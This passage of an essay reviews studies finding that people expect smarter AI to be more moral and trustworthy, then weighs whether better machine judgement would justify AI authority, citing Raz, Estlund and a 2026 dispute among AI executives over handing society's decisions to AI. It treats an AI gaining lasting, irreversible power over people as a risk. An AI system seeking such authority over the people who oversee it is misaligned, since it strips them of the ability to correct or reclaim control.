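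In another study's hypothetical scenario, a breakthrough suddenly raised Tom or OmegaAI from very low to superhuman intelligence. People expected both to become more moral, and OmegaAI more so than Tom.

Participants in the earlier studies might have meant only that a clever machine would know more about morality. For the last three studies, Myers and Everett therefore distinguished moral competence from moral motivation. Competence meant knowing moral norms, foreseeing good and bad outcomes, and being able to explain why an act was wrong. Motivation meant wanting to avoid harm, help others and be fair. The researchers also told participants to understand intelligence only as instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are.

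In the final study, 365 people read about the same kind of breakthrough and rated how much it would change each quality, from −50 to 50. The table gives the average rating divided by the standard deviation of the ratings, so zero would mean that people expected no change on average.

| Quality | OmegaAI | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Moral competence | +1.25 | +1.25 |
| Moral motivation | +0.92 | +0.89 |
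| Trustworthiness | +0.78 | +0.22 |
| Dangerousness | +0.46 | +0.20 |

We can reasonably expect a more intelligent machine to be more competent. Expecting it to be more morally motivated is much harder to defend, because skill in achieving goals gives a machine no obvious reason to want good ones. Yet the expectation about motivation matters more for trust. Participants who expected a larger rise in moral motivation tended to expect a larger rise in trustworthiness, while expected competence had no such effect once the researchers controlled for motivation. Participants also expected OmegaAI to become more dangerous, so they were not simply naive about intelligent machines, although the results on danger varied from study to study.

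Several of these studies compared very low intelligence with very high intelligence, which may exaggerate the effect, because a machine with almost no abilities can hardly care about fairness. But in two of the pilot studies the AI started at about the level of existing models, and people still expected it to become more moral as it became more intelligent. All the machines were imaginary, and participants didn't have to rely on them.

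People who expect intelligent machines to be moral may be roughly right about today's commercial models, since larger ones agree more closely with human moral judgments. Myers and Everett attribute this largely to companies training their models to behave well. They worry that people who credit the good behaviour to intelligence will see less need for that training.

People also judge advisers by what they recommend and how they speak. Myers and Everett, in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, report four earlier studies, with 2,604 participants, in which people distrusted machines that gave utilitarian advice. If utilitarianism is true, they distrusted the machines for giving correct advice. Dolan (2026), in *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence*, describes a study in which trust in a machine depended on how well its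 communication style suited the seriousness of the situation. A suitable style is useful in an adviser, but a machine can acquire one without getting better at moral judgment.

In 2025, Danica Dillion and colleagues compared advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o with advice from *The Ethicist*, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Americans rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. This shows that many people would be willing to take moral advice from a machine. The ratings are weak evidence that the model's advice was better, because the raters had only their own judgement to rely on. They may have preferred the answer that was better written or closer to what they already thought.

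### Better judgement and the right to decide

Even if we could be sure that a machine judged better than we do, that would not mean it should be in charge. The American philosopher David Estlund imagines saying to someone who claims to know best, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" In hospitals, for example, a surgeon usually knows more than her patient about whether he needs an operation, but she may not operate if he understands the risks and refuses.

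In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz argued that one person normally has legitimate authority over another if the second would better comply with the reasons that already apply to him by following the first person's directions than by deciding for himself. On this view, a machine could gain authority partly by being wise. But Raz made an exception for matters in which it is more important that people decide for themselves than that they decide well. Choosing whom to marry is presumably one such matter, but it is less obvious whether governing a country is.

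AI companies argued publicly about this in November 2026. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some employees at Anthropic, which makes Claude, think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems and in many cases should. She quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as having said that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", but noted that he also thinks there will be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they decide worse. Anthropic replied that Amodei has often called for human control and that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

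Executives at other companies opposed the position Mills attributed to Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". His colleague Dean Ball had already urged people to reject what he called the industry's "silent consensus" that machines will eventually run society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people hold this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good.

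Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro reports that Amodei said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that society should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He distinguished letting AI govern from letting it finish a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. Axios stood by its story.

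Amodei and Altman both say they want people to remain in charge, and both sell systems that do more and more of people's work. It is harder to say which decisions amount to governing. Driving a car does not, but deciding who gets what is a large part of what governments do. Mills also cites a 2024 essay in which Amodei described a possible economy where AI systems would distribute resources according to what they thought it made sense to reward in people.

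Because moral expertise is hard to check, people have another reason to keep control over machines, even if they care only about good decisions. Someone who trusts the wrong doctor can find another, and voters can remove a bad government, but people who gave a machine lasting power over them might be unable to take it back. People who keep control will sometimes overrule a machine that was right. For example, if driverless cars are safer than human drivers, insisting on human drivers will lead to more deaths. Such harms are easier to accept when a mistaken handover of power would be impossible to reverse.

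People might also keep control in name only. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science. A minister who cannot follow a machine's reasons for a pension reform may sign whatever it recommends. Voters could still dismiss her, but her successor would not be able to follow the machine's reasons either.
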